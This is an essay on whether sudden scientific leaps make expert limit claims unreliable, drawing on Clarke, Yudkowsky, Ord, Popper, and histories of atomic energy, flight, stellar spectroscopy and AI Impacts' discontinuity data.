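# Do sudden leaps in science make it unwise to set limits on near-term capabilities?

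## The argument from sudden leaps, and what counts as a limit

Scientists and engineers often state in public what a technology cannot do, or cannot do yet. A *limit claim* is a statement that a capability is out of reach altogether, out of reach of a particular method, or out of reach before a particular date. *Capability* means what a technology can do under test, whether or not anybody uses it. An *asserted ceiling* is a numerical limit claim, a maximum that an expert publishes for a quantity before anyone knows the outcome, such as the highest life expectancy that any country will reach.

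Governments, companies and researchers rely on limit claims when they decide what to prepare for, and many of these claims have failed, some within a few years. The well-known failures tend to involve a *leap*, a gain much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Where there is a trend to measure against, a leap measured in years of progress at the earlier rate is called a *discontinuity*. If a machine's speed had risen by one unit a year and then rose by ten units in a single step, the discontinuity would be about ten years.

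Some writers conclude from failed predictions that it is unwise to set firm limits on what a technology will do in the next few years. Others think those predictions are famous mainly because they were wrong.

### The argument and its main versions

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Experts have declared many capabilities impossible or distant.
2. Many of those capabilities arrived soon afterwards.
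3. Nobody can tell in advance which of today's limit claims will fail in the same way.
4. So nobody should rely on today's limit claims.

The history in steps 1 and 2 shows only that experts can be wrong. The argument depends mostly on step 3. If we could tell sound limits from unsound ones beforehand, the old failures would only be a reason to sort them carefully.

The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the argument its most quoted form. His first law, published in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." The law is half a joke (Clarke explains that in physics "elderly" means over thirty), but he built a serious distinction around it, between two ways that forecasters fail. In a "failure of nerve",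 the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but the most important fact hasn't been discovered yet.

Clarke's best example of failed nerve is a 1926 calculation by a Professor A. W. Bickerton, who wanted to show that no rocket could reach the Moon. A Soviet probe hit the Moon thirty-three years later. Clarke criticizes the calculation in the long extracts that Arsov (2025) reprints in *Quotes*. Bickerton reasoned that an object needs a speed of seven miles a second to escape the Earth, which requires 15,180 calories of energy for each gram. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, yields less than 1,500 calories a gram, so he concluded that it could not lift even itself off the planet. His arithmetic is right, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape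 too, when it can burn close to the ground and transfer its energy to a much smaller payload. Rocket fuels such as kerosene with liquid oxygen also hold more energy by weight than nitroglycerine does.

Clarke treats this kind of error as a lack of courage, which seems unfair to Bickerton, who made an ordinary mistake in physics. A careful reader could have caught it in 1926, since the rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had explained the point about fuels years before. So failures of nerve give fairly weak support to the idea that bad limits look like good ones beforehand. Failures of imagination support it better. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would go through every known source of energy, rule each one out,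 and call the idea nonsense. Every step would be correct by the physics of the day. Clarke thinks breakthroughs of this sort "can never be anticipated".

A later version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad intellectual range of a human. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) writes that major technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the people who are about to build them. He cites Wilbur Wright on flight and the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi on atomic energy. He argues that not seeing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He accepts that such forecasts are sometimes right, since people also called powered flight decades away when it was. People outside the leading project are even less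 able to judge, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders judge by average knowledge. Tools also improve. The most common answer to a question he asked on Twitter was that a single computer-science graduate could do in a week what the whole field had been able to do with neural networks only five years earlier.

Yudkowsky also tried the argument on a panel of prominent AI researchers who had agreed at a conference that AGI was far off. He asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. Between them they named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores then stood at 50 to 60%. Within months there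 was a result of around 70%, so that limit still held when he wrote, but by a smaller margin. He reads the silence as a sign that the panel had no model behind its confidence about the long run. He may be right, but the silence is weak evidence, since two panelists did go on to name limits specific enough to check. Caution was also a reasonable response to a surprise question in public, with the head of DeepMind in the room, who Yudkowsky remarks might have had his company do whatever they named.

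The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more careful argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. He grants that eminent scientists' dismissal of a technology is a reason to be sceptical of it, "but not to bet our lives against it". *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky by a writer then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the sentence. Ord's argument needs much less historical support than Clarke's, which requires declarations of impossibility to be usually wrong. Ord has to show only that they are wrong often enough to matter when the stakes are extreme. A limit claim with a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong may be good enough for planning a product but far too weak for ruling out a catastrophe.

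### Four kinds of limit

"It can't be done" covers at least four different statements, and a sudden leap bears on each of them differently.

| Kind of limit claim | Everyday example | Can a sudden leap refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law limit: a law of nature forbids it | A refrigerator with its door open will never cool a closed kitchen | No, unless the law is wrong or somebody has misapplied it |
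| Method limit: a given method cannot reach it | No ship will carry passengers from Southampton to New York in a day | Only a leap within that method; a different method leaves the claim true |
| Date limit: nobody will do it before a given date | Nobody will sell a cure for the common cold before 2030 | Yes, directly |
| Adoption limit: it is possible, but wide use is not close | Most houses on this street will not have heat pumps in five years | Rarely by itself, since people still have to buy and install the thing |

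The refrigerator cannot cool the kitchen because it releases into the room all the heat it removes from its interior, plus the heat from the electricity it uses. No improvement in refrigerators would change that. But real law limits are rare, and people often claim to have found one when they have only established a method limit. Bickerton called the Moon rocket "basically impossible", as if it would break a law of physics. He had shown only that a lump of nitroglycerine cannot throw all of itself into space, which is still true but does not show that a rocket can't get there.

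A method limit can thus remain true after a leap but no longer matter. The ship in the table still cannot cross the Atlantic in a day, but travellers stopped caring once they could fly. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician, could not finish his mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, because nobody at the time could cut cogs and gears precisely enough. A dozen years after his death, his biographer wrote that the machine would doubtless "forever remain" a theoretical possibility. Clarke answers that by the time he was writing, thousands of computers were working on Babbage's principles, with electronics in place of the gears. The biographer had judged the workshops of his time fairly, but their limits did not justify the word "forever".

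Date limits are the kind that a leap can overturn outright, and also the kind that bear on near-term planning. A vague date makes such a limit hard to check. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years", and that he wished the public would leave it out of their thinking. He had reason for doubt. As Clarke reconstructs it, the bomb of the day weighed five tons, and a rocket to deliver it between continents would have to weigh about 200 tons, when the German V-2 weighed fourteen. Soviet engineers made the same calculation, built the 200-ton rocket, and by 1957 were putting satellites into orbit. Clarke, who campaigned for space flight and is not a neutral witness, calls the episode the greatest failure of nerve in history. But twelve years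 is "many" by some standards, and because Bush gave no number, nobody can establish whether he was wrong.

His own law is of little help here. He wrote that his concern was "with what, not with when", and that it made no difference to his inquiry whether something took ten years or ten thousand. Even if every recorded claim that something was impossible had turned out false, claims such as "not before 2030" could still all be right.

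*Adoption*, meaning how much people use a technology and what that use changes, proceeds at its own pace. In an article of about 1970, Clarke tells of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who saw no need for the telephone in England because the country had plenty of messenger boys. He also recalls critics who expected little of the motor car because there were no roads outside the cities. (He gives no source for either story.) The engineer and the critics did not deny that the inventions worked, but they underestimated what people would do once they had them. Limits on adoption can therefore be badly wrong, but in these cases people had to lay wires and build roads before the limits failed, and Clarke says that covering the United States with roads took a lifetime.

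### Can anyone predict knowledge?

The idea that nobody can tell in advance which limits will fail also has a theoretical defence, which the philosopher Karl Popper gave in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its future. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, sets out the steps of his argument: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, and therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

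The argument depends on its middle step, which in its short form is close to a truism. It says that anyone who could work out today the content of tomorrow's discovery would have made the discovery today. The economic journalist Samuel Brittan, in a line that Routledge prints with the book, described new knowledge as that "which by definition we do not have today". Popper admitted that the short form is persuasive but not a logical proof, and he referred readers to a longer argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

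The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who lectured on *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* in 1972, illustrated the same idea in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that the prediction can no longer come true, because giving that description amounted to inventing the wheel.

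The example works because the wheel is a new idea, but many forecasts about technology don't require foreseeing one. An engineer can forecast that batteries will get cheaper next year without knowing which improvement will lower the price. Popper and MacIntyre rule out foreseeing the content of a radically new idea. They leave room for extrapolating a trend towards a goal that people can already describe, and most claims about near-term limits concern such goals.

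Where the argument does apply, it applies to promises as well as limits. If nobody can foresee the discoveries of the next ten years, then a prediction that something will arrive by 2035 depends on unknown knowledge as much as a prediction that it won't. New knowledge can reveal obstacles as well as open routes. Before 1905 there was no known reason why ever more powerful engines could not push a vehicle to any speed, and then Einstein's relativity supplied one. Clarke himself made errors in both directions. A novel he wrote in 1947 put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years later than the actual one. In the article of about 1970, he expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001, and within ten years a home console with a screen, a camera and a keyboard through which anyone could exchange pictures and text with anyone else. Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry more openly than many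 who cite him. He thinks confident predictions about timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and he applies the same doubt to people who say that AGI is near.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable, given the right knowledge. If he is right, the laws of nature set the only permanent limits, and everything else that people call impossible could be done with knowledge we don't yet have. Clarke made the stronger claim that whatever is theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough, whereas Deutsch says only that it *can* be achieved.

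Neither statement includes a useful timescale. Deutsch gives no rate at which the right knowledge is discovered, so his principle is compatible with a given machine being built next spring or in the year 3000. Clarke does suggest that anything achievable at all should be achievable within a century, but that is too broad a range to help someone planning for the next five years. A person can accept Deutsch's principle and consistently say that nobody will do a certain thing before 2030.

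### The counterargument

Critics of the argument from leaps argue that people remember the limit claims that failed and forget the ones that held, so a list of famous failures is a bad guide to how often such claims fail. *Failures in technology forecasting?* observes that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same few cases, and that people looking for failures were always likely to find some. Critics also argue that a leap in one part of a process doesn't improve the other parts, so a limit can still hold because of a *bottleneck*, the part that holds back the whole process when other parts speed up.

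This kind of distortion, which arises when people pick or remember cases because of how they turned out, is a *selection effect*. It hides the *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in the whole class of similar cases. Suppose experts have made 1,000 limit claims and 99% of them held. Ten failed, and a determined search turns up four of those. If only 1% had held, the same search would also turn up four failures. The list would look the same in either case, so it gives almost no help in telling which is true. Four claims drawn at random, all of them wrong, would help much more, because the chance of that is about 96% if only 1% of claims held and one in a hundred million if 99% did.

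The experts' record also depends on which of their rejections are counted. Isaac Asimov replied to Clarke in 1977 with the corollary that when the lay public rallies fervently to an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. The experts' record improves a great deal if the count includes perpetual-motion machines and miracle cures.

*Calibration* is a different test. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. By that standard, an expert who gives ten inventions a 10% chance each, and sees one of them appear, has made no error, even though people may cite that one as evidence that experts are closed-minded. This test can't be applied to a claim that something is "impossible" unless the speaker gives a probability.

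Selected cases still carry information when the class they come from is small, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting?*. If history contains about a hundred important technological advances, and two of them, aircraft and nuclear weapons, took almost the whole world by surprise, then the chance that another important advance will do the same is at least 2%. That may be enough for Ord's purposes, but it is far below Clarke's "very probably wrong".

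## Case histories: atomic energy, flight and the chemistry of stars

The historical part of the argument from leaps relies on a few stories. Atomic energy and powered flight appear in almost every version, and an older favourite is the philosopher Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. In each story, an expert dismissed something that later happened. But the experts dismissed different sorts of thing, and some had much better reasons than others.

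### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on a quarter-century of work on transmutation, the turning of one element into another. He granted that the process might give "very much more energy than the proton supplied", but not on average, and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". *The Times* reported the talk the next day, and *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the passage.

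The process Rutherford meant required a machine to accelerate protons, the positively charged nuclei of hydrogen. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account of the meeting in *Nature*, describes how John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium with energies of up to 700,000 electronvolts. A lithium nucleus that takes in a proton splits into two helium nuclei and releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 25 times the proton's original energy. About one proton in 25 would therefore have to cause this reaction just to recover the energy in the beam. Almost none did, because nuclei are tiny and their positive charge repels the proton. Rutherford was right about this process, and he would still be right today. *Advent calendar #23* compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter from the CERN laboratory.

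In a chain reaction, each reaction releases the particles that cause the next, so no beam is needed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that the report "set me pondering" and that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed the road at Southampton Row in London. If neutrons could split the nuclei of some element, and each nucleus released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of that element would keep the reaction going.

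Neutrons can reach the nucleus easily because they carry no electric charge, so it does not repel them. Whether the reaction grows depends on how many of the neutrons from one split nucleus go on to split another. If the average is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is two, the number of splits doubles at every step, and after eighty doublings about a kilogram of uranium has split. In practice, some neutrons escape through the surface, and some nuclei absorb neutrons without splitting. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The reaction can therefore sustain itself only above a minimum size, the critical mass. Szilard believed that his patent application of spring 1934 was the first document to develop that concept.

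James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, but Szilard had no evidence for his guess that some element gives out more neutrons than it absorbs. He suspected beryllium only because the published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and much of his patent describes reactions that would not have worked. When he suggested testing a large mass of beryllium, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". The historian Spencer Weart writes that for over five years Szilard alone concentrated on these problems.

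In his memoir, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls experimenting on indium in 1938 and finding that neutrons did not split it. He then gave up, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, to withdraw it. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. Barium is only a little more than half as heavy as uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which is nuclear fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram on the 26th.

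That letter seems better evidence for the argument from leaps than Rutherford's speech. Szilard knew the idea better than anyone and badly wanted it to work, yet he lost faith in it in the same month that the missing fact was discovered.

Fission could easily have been discovered sooner. Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* recounts that Enrico Fermi split uranium in 1934 without knowing it. He thought he had made a new, heavier element, and his 1938 Nobel Prize was for discoveries of that kind. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested that the nucleus might have broken up, but nobody listened. Even a forecaster who knew in 1933 that fission was possible would have had no way to tell whether it would be discovered in 1934 or 1938.

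How wrong Rutherford was depends on which version of his words one accepts. According to Science News, he qualified the remark with the phrase "with our present knowledge", which makes it true. A 1939 biography by A. S. Eve, which the editors of Szilard's memoir cite, has him saying, perhaps on another occasion, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to an extent that would be of commercial value. He had no way to support that claim. According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that even the great Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. This answers Eve's version well but doesn't apply to the one in Science News. Shortly before the moonshine sentence, the report in *Nature* even hints at the eventual solution by calling the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research".

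The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the atomic bomb followed in 1945, far more powerful than earlier weapons would have suggested. A reactor first produced electricity only in 1951 (Europhysics News, 2011). Rutherford's 1933 remark was about a source of power, so an electricity company could have relied on it for eighteen years without loss, but a government that took it as an assurance about weapons could have relied on it for only twelve.

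Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and adopted a "quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that this energy might be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. That fear would give him a motive to mislead the public, but it doesn't prove that he did. Toby Ord mentions the theory in a footnote to *The Precipice* and answers that the public assertions of leading authorities were untrustworthy either way. Michael Aird, who wrote *Failures in technology forecasting?*, would limit that lesson to cases where an expert plausibly has a reason to hide something.

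Aird mainly objects that Rutherford's remark helped bring about its own refutation. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning", which makes it sound as if the discovery was about to happen anyway. (Szilard gave no exact day. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* puts it on 12 September, the day of the *Times* report.) But Ord explains in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism grated on Szilard and inspired him to look for a way round it, so Aird finds the failed prediction less surprising than it first appears.

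A commenter under the post replied that this helps Ord's case, because it shows how unpredictable discovery is. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt a major one. The commenter added that if expert denials regularly backfired, the biggest risks would come from the things experts ruled out most firmly. Aird partly conceded the first point. On the second, he expects any such effect to be small compared with ordinary error and a weak tendency for experts to be right. Denials do sometimes motivate scientists. Science News reports that Frederick Reines, who detected the neutrino with Clyde Cowan in the 1950s, pursued it because everybody had told him it was impossible.

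Rutherford's challenge to Szilard probably made little difference to when atomic energy arrived. Hahn and Strassmann were not following Szilard's idea when they discovered fission. After that, Fermi thought of the chain reaction independently, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was the first to publish evidence that fission releases neutrons.

### Fermi's ten percent

Szilard immediately expected fission to release neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do, which leaves the two fragments of a uranium nucleus with too many. He wanted to keep this idea from the Germans. Around the end of January 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physics professor at Columbia University in New York, to warn Fermi, who was also working there.

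*The Intellectual Migration* reports that Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to find out why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and therefore that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

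The experiment needed little money. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium and got permission to use a laboratory at Columbia. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's team soon saw them too, with a differently designed experiment.

Aird thinks Fermi's ten percent may not have been a mistake. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean something far below ten percent, so Fermi communicated badly, but he may still have been well calibrated. Judging that would require a fair sample of his other forecasts. One commenter agreed that the number changed how he saw the incident. He wrote that "things would look very different" if everyone knew that experts who ridicule worries about AGI really meant ten percent. Another commenter saw little practical difference between a wrong forecast and a correct one that misleads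 everyone who hears it. He also called the number a red herring. Less than four years before running the first reactor, Fermi thought that a chain reaction was more likely than not to be impossible, which suggests that most of the information he needed was not yet available to him. Aird replied that people can ask experts for a number, as Rabi did.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a companion page to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is harder on Fermi. They ask what physical argument he had for "Nuts!" and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him. Some defenders have suggested that he had good grounds: if radioactivity could set off more radioactivity in a cascade, the Earth should have exploded long ago. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can always find arguments at least that plausible against true claims, and that an unexploded Earth is weak evidence about what engineers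 can do by arranging atoms on purpose.

The criticism is right that Szilard had a physical reason to expect neutrons, and his account gives no reason on Fermi's side. But it relies heavily on the fact that Fermi turned out to be wrong, and seeing the neutrons did not settle whether a chain reaction would work. That spring Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, found that the uranium gave out more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that the mixture would sustain a reaction. The physicist George Placzek then told them they were wrong, because the water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less of it, the uranium would absorb more. Szilard began to think about graphite instead, and by July his calculations looked promising. The American Nuclear Society's remark that his concept "worked the first time it was tried" leaves out the earlier attempts with beryllium,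 indium and water. Fermi's ten percent was probably too low for the neutrons alone, but as an estimate for everything a chain reaction required, it was pessimistic rather than foolish.

The companion page also conflates Szilard's 1933 idea with the 1939 conversation, and it says that Fermi lost the argument over secrecy. Szilard remembered the first round of that argument differently. Fermi initially agreed to hold back the Columbia results, but after Joliot's paper he insisted that secrecy made no sense. The head of the physics department decided in favor of publishing, and the papers appeared in April 1939.

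Yudkowsky notes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird observes that even Harry Truman heard about the project only when he became president, while the British, German and Soviet governments had programmes of their own. Wartime secrecy therefore explains much of the surprise in 1945, so not all of it is evidence that the technology was hard to foresee.

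### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew two years after that conversation. Some argue from this that if the inventor was wrong by a factor of 25, nobody else's forecast deserves much trust.

The Wright brothers never thought that a law of nature prevented human flight. In a 1909 deposition, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur recalled that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and Orville came to doubt this because so many kinds of animal fly, from insects to mammals. A run of failures had discouraged others. *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers' own account, describes high hopes between 1885 and 1900 that people would soon fly. Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a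 machine that Clément Ader built at the French government's expense failed, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in their experiments.

By the end of the summer of 1901, the Wrights were discouraged too. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* attributes this to their new glider, which performed worse than the previous year's despite having almost twice the wing area. It was the largest glider anyone had flown, but it nose-dived and had too little lift for its drag. The brothers went home to Dayton and nearly gave up on flight.

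The trouble was partly that engineers of the time used a wrong number to calculate lift. They multiplied the wing area, the square of the airspeed, a figure for the wing's shape and angle, and a constant for the pressure of moving air. For the constant they used 0.005, which the English engineer John Smeaton had worked out in the eighteenth century for designing windmills. The true value is about 0.0033, so every wing produced about a third less lift than the formula predicted.

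The Wrights mounted a flat plate and a small curved wing on a horizontal wheel attached to a bicycle, at an angle where the two forces should balance according to Lilienthal's tables. They rode up and down the streets of Dayton to make a steady wind. The wheel turned, so something in the calculation was wrong. They then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings at dozens of angles. By the middle of December they knew that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, that the error was in Smeaton's constant, and that a wing works better with its highest point nearer the front. These results removed most of the basis for Wilbur's gloom, which had been well founded in August.

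Aird doubts that the famous remark was a forecast. It survives only in Wilbur's account seven years later, when such a story made the achievement sound more remarkable. He may have invented it, exaggerated it in memory, or said it once in frustration. The remark was also private, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public. A commenter on the post objected that this was speculation, with no evidence that Ord and Yudkowsky had misread the story.

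Some evidence suggests that Wilbur was expressing frustration. The Centennial of Flight Commission gives two more versions of his remark. In one, he predicted that men would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. In the other, recalled by Orville, he said it would not happen "within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34, so fifty years was roughly the rest of his lifetime, and he probably did say something of the kind. But nobody means a thousand years as an estimate, and the remark sounds like one a tired man would make to his brother after a bad summer.

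Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, draws a narrower lesson that survives these doubts. People foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945, and some predicted them decades too early. The hopes of the 1890s and Wilbur's despair are both examples of this mistiming.

### Comte and the stars

Comte founded positivism, the doctrine that knowledge should stick to what people can observe. In 1835 he chose the chemistry of the stars as his example of something science could never know. Astronomers could study the shapes, sizes and movements of stars, he wrote, but could not "by any means" study their chemical composition, and their temperature would "necessarily always be concealed from us". He assumed that chemists needed a sample in the laboratory, which they could not get from a star.

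Spectroscopy gets round this by using the star's light. Each chemical element, as a hot gas, emits light only at specific wavelengths, and a cooler gas of the same element absorbs light at those same wavelengths. The outer layers of a star therefore absorb particular colours from the light passing through them, and these show up as dark lines when a prism spreads the light out. Astronomers identify the elements by matching the lines with the patterns that known elements produce in a laboratory. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen connected the lines to chemical elements in Heidelberg around 1860, and astronomers were soon using the method to study the chemistry of stars.

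Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these dark lines in sunlight about twenty years before Comte wrote. Much of the evidence was already in print, but nobody could interpret it yet. Comte's mistake resembles Bickerton's about the Moon rocket. Comte considered one method, correctly found that it would fail, and wrote that the task was impossible "by any means". His case is the hardest of these to explain away, because he published the claim, evidently meant it, and nobody disputes what he said.

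The cases differ a good deal in how long the pessimism lasted.

| Statement | What was missing | When it turned up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte, 1835: the chemistry of stars will stay unknown | The link between spectral lines and elements | About 1860 | Astronomers identified elements in stars in the 1860s |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for 50 years | The right constant for lift, and better wings | December 1901 | Powered flight in 1903 |
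| Rutherford, 1933: no useful power from atoms | An element that gives out more neutrons than it absorbs | 1938–39 | Reactor in 1942, electricity in 1951 |
| Fermi, early 1939: ten percent for a chain reaction | A measurement of neutrons from fission, then a workable design | March 1939 for the neutrons | Reactor in 1942 |

Comte's and Rutherford's claims would have been right if limited to "not in the next five years." Wright's would still have been wrong, and so would a flat "no" from Fermi. In Wright's and Fermi's cases, people already knew which question to ask and could answer it with a cheap experiment, using a wheel on a bicycle or a borrowed gram of radium. Comte and Rutherford lacked facts that nobody knew how to look for. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking whether any near-term limit depends on something that a few months of testing could change.

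### Four failures out of a thousand

Popular lists of failed predictions contain many more examples, usually without sources. Yudkowsky had linked to a list of quotations denying that flight was possible, and Aird checked the first and last. He could substantiate the first, but he found the last only on other pages that repeated it to inspire readers.

The Irish Times' *Future imperfect*, by the biochemist William Reville, is a typical list, with more than a dozen quotations and no references. It quotes Rutherford as calling the energy from breaking down the atom "a very poor kind of thing", and dates the remark to "shortly after splitting the atom for the first time". The remark is real, since *The Times* and *Nature* both reported his "moonshine" comment within a week. But Rutherford did his decisive experiments on breaking up nitrogen nuclei in 1919, fourteen years before the speech. And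 in *The Times* he called the proton beam a poor "way of producing energy", whereas the list applies the criticism to atomic energy in general.

Reville may not have changed the words himself. Reporters were already paraphrasing freely, and a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), printed in New Zealand two days after the talk, has a different wording again. The version on the list, though, extends a sound limit on one method to everything, and that broader limit is unsound.

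Even if every case were perfectly sourced, the selection problem would remain. Take again the 1,000 limit claims of which either ten or 990 failed, and suppose that a person hunting for failures has an even chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding at least four is about 83% if ten failed and almost 100% if 990 did. Finding at least four therefore favours 990 failures over ten by a factor of only 1.2, and a reader who began with even odds should move to about 55 to 45. If four claims drawn at random had all failed, the factor would be 0.99⁴ divided by 0.01⁴, or roughly 96 million.

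Someone who found half of all the failures would have five if there were ten and 495 if there were 990, so finding only a handful after a hard search would be good evidence that failures are rare. Aird speculates that clear cases may be scarce, since Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell keep returning to the same murky ones. He admits that he hadn't searched for others, and that the three may have copied from one another. The stories about Rutherford, Fermi and the surprise of Hiroshima also all concern one technology, so even if they had been drawn at random, they would be weaker evidence than three unrelated cases.

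One commenter on Aird's post argued that small samples can teach a great deal. For example, someone who has no idea what a gram is learns a lot from hearing the weight of one jelly baby. Aird agreed, but only if the jelly baby is picked at random. Another commenter worried that critics can always find a reason not to count a failed prediction as a serious one, such as that the speaker was exaggerating, hiding something or talking in private. He doubted that these four cases were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. Aird rightly thought this was a good point. A critic who excuses the failures also has to throw out the denials that proved correct but were private, vague or insincere.

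Even with the doubtful cases removed, Comte's alone refutes the idea that whatever a leading thinker confidently rules out must be impossible. Aird says the cases should hardly move anyone who didn't start out believing that experts are almost certainly right, though he suspects that many people do. To learn how often confident expert denials turn out to be wrong, someone has to choose cases without looking at how the experts fared. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a sample that comes closer to this, a collection of technologies that broke sharply with their own earlier trend, compiled by the research group AI Impacts.

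## Measured trends: how often progress jumps

Kokotajlo was a main author of the collection he recommended, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve in one sudden jump, so it looked for a baseline in the history of other technologies, from cathedrals to particle accelerators. The collection includes smooth trends as well as ones that jumped, which makes it more useful than a list of famous failures.

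### Years of progress at the old rate

The method needs a quantity measured over a long period, such as the height of the tallest building. The researchers estimate how fast it was rising before a new record, convert the gain into years of progress at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed to get the size of the discontinuity. In their example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, but five years later it reaches 800. The extra 200 units amount to 100 years of progress, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts records any discontinuity of at least ten years and calls those of 100 years or more "large".

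To identify a jump in progress, researchers must first judge how fast progress was before it. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers treated each trend as either linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year), and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. They called a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged that the new record clearly broke with an established trend, which ruled out departures from a line fitted to a few scattered points.

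Nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case. Explosives are usually measured by their power relative to the same mass of TNT. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the best explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 on this measure in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. The earlier improvement was two doublings, or one every 500 years or so on an exponential trend. The jump to nuclear weapons was a 2,250-fold increase, or slightly more than 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier rate.

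AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the figure at around 7,000 years. Rounding could explain most of the difference. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had yet made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, so the round figure of 2 is slightly too high. A rise from 0.55 to 1.8 would fit the same rough description and gives about 6,600 years. The assumed shape of the trend matters far more. A straight line through the round figures gives about three million years, while AI Impacts says only that its alternative trends all give more than 3,000 years. The exact number of years therefore means little, although the bomb was far off any plausible trend.

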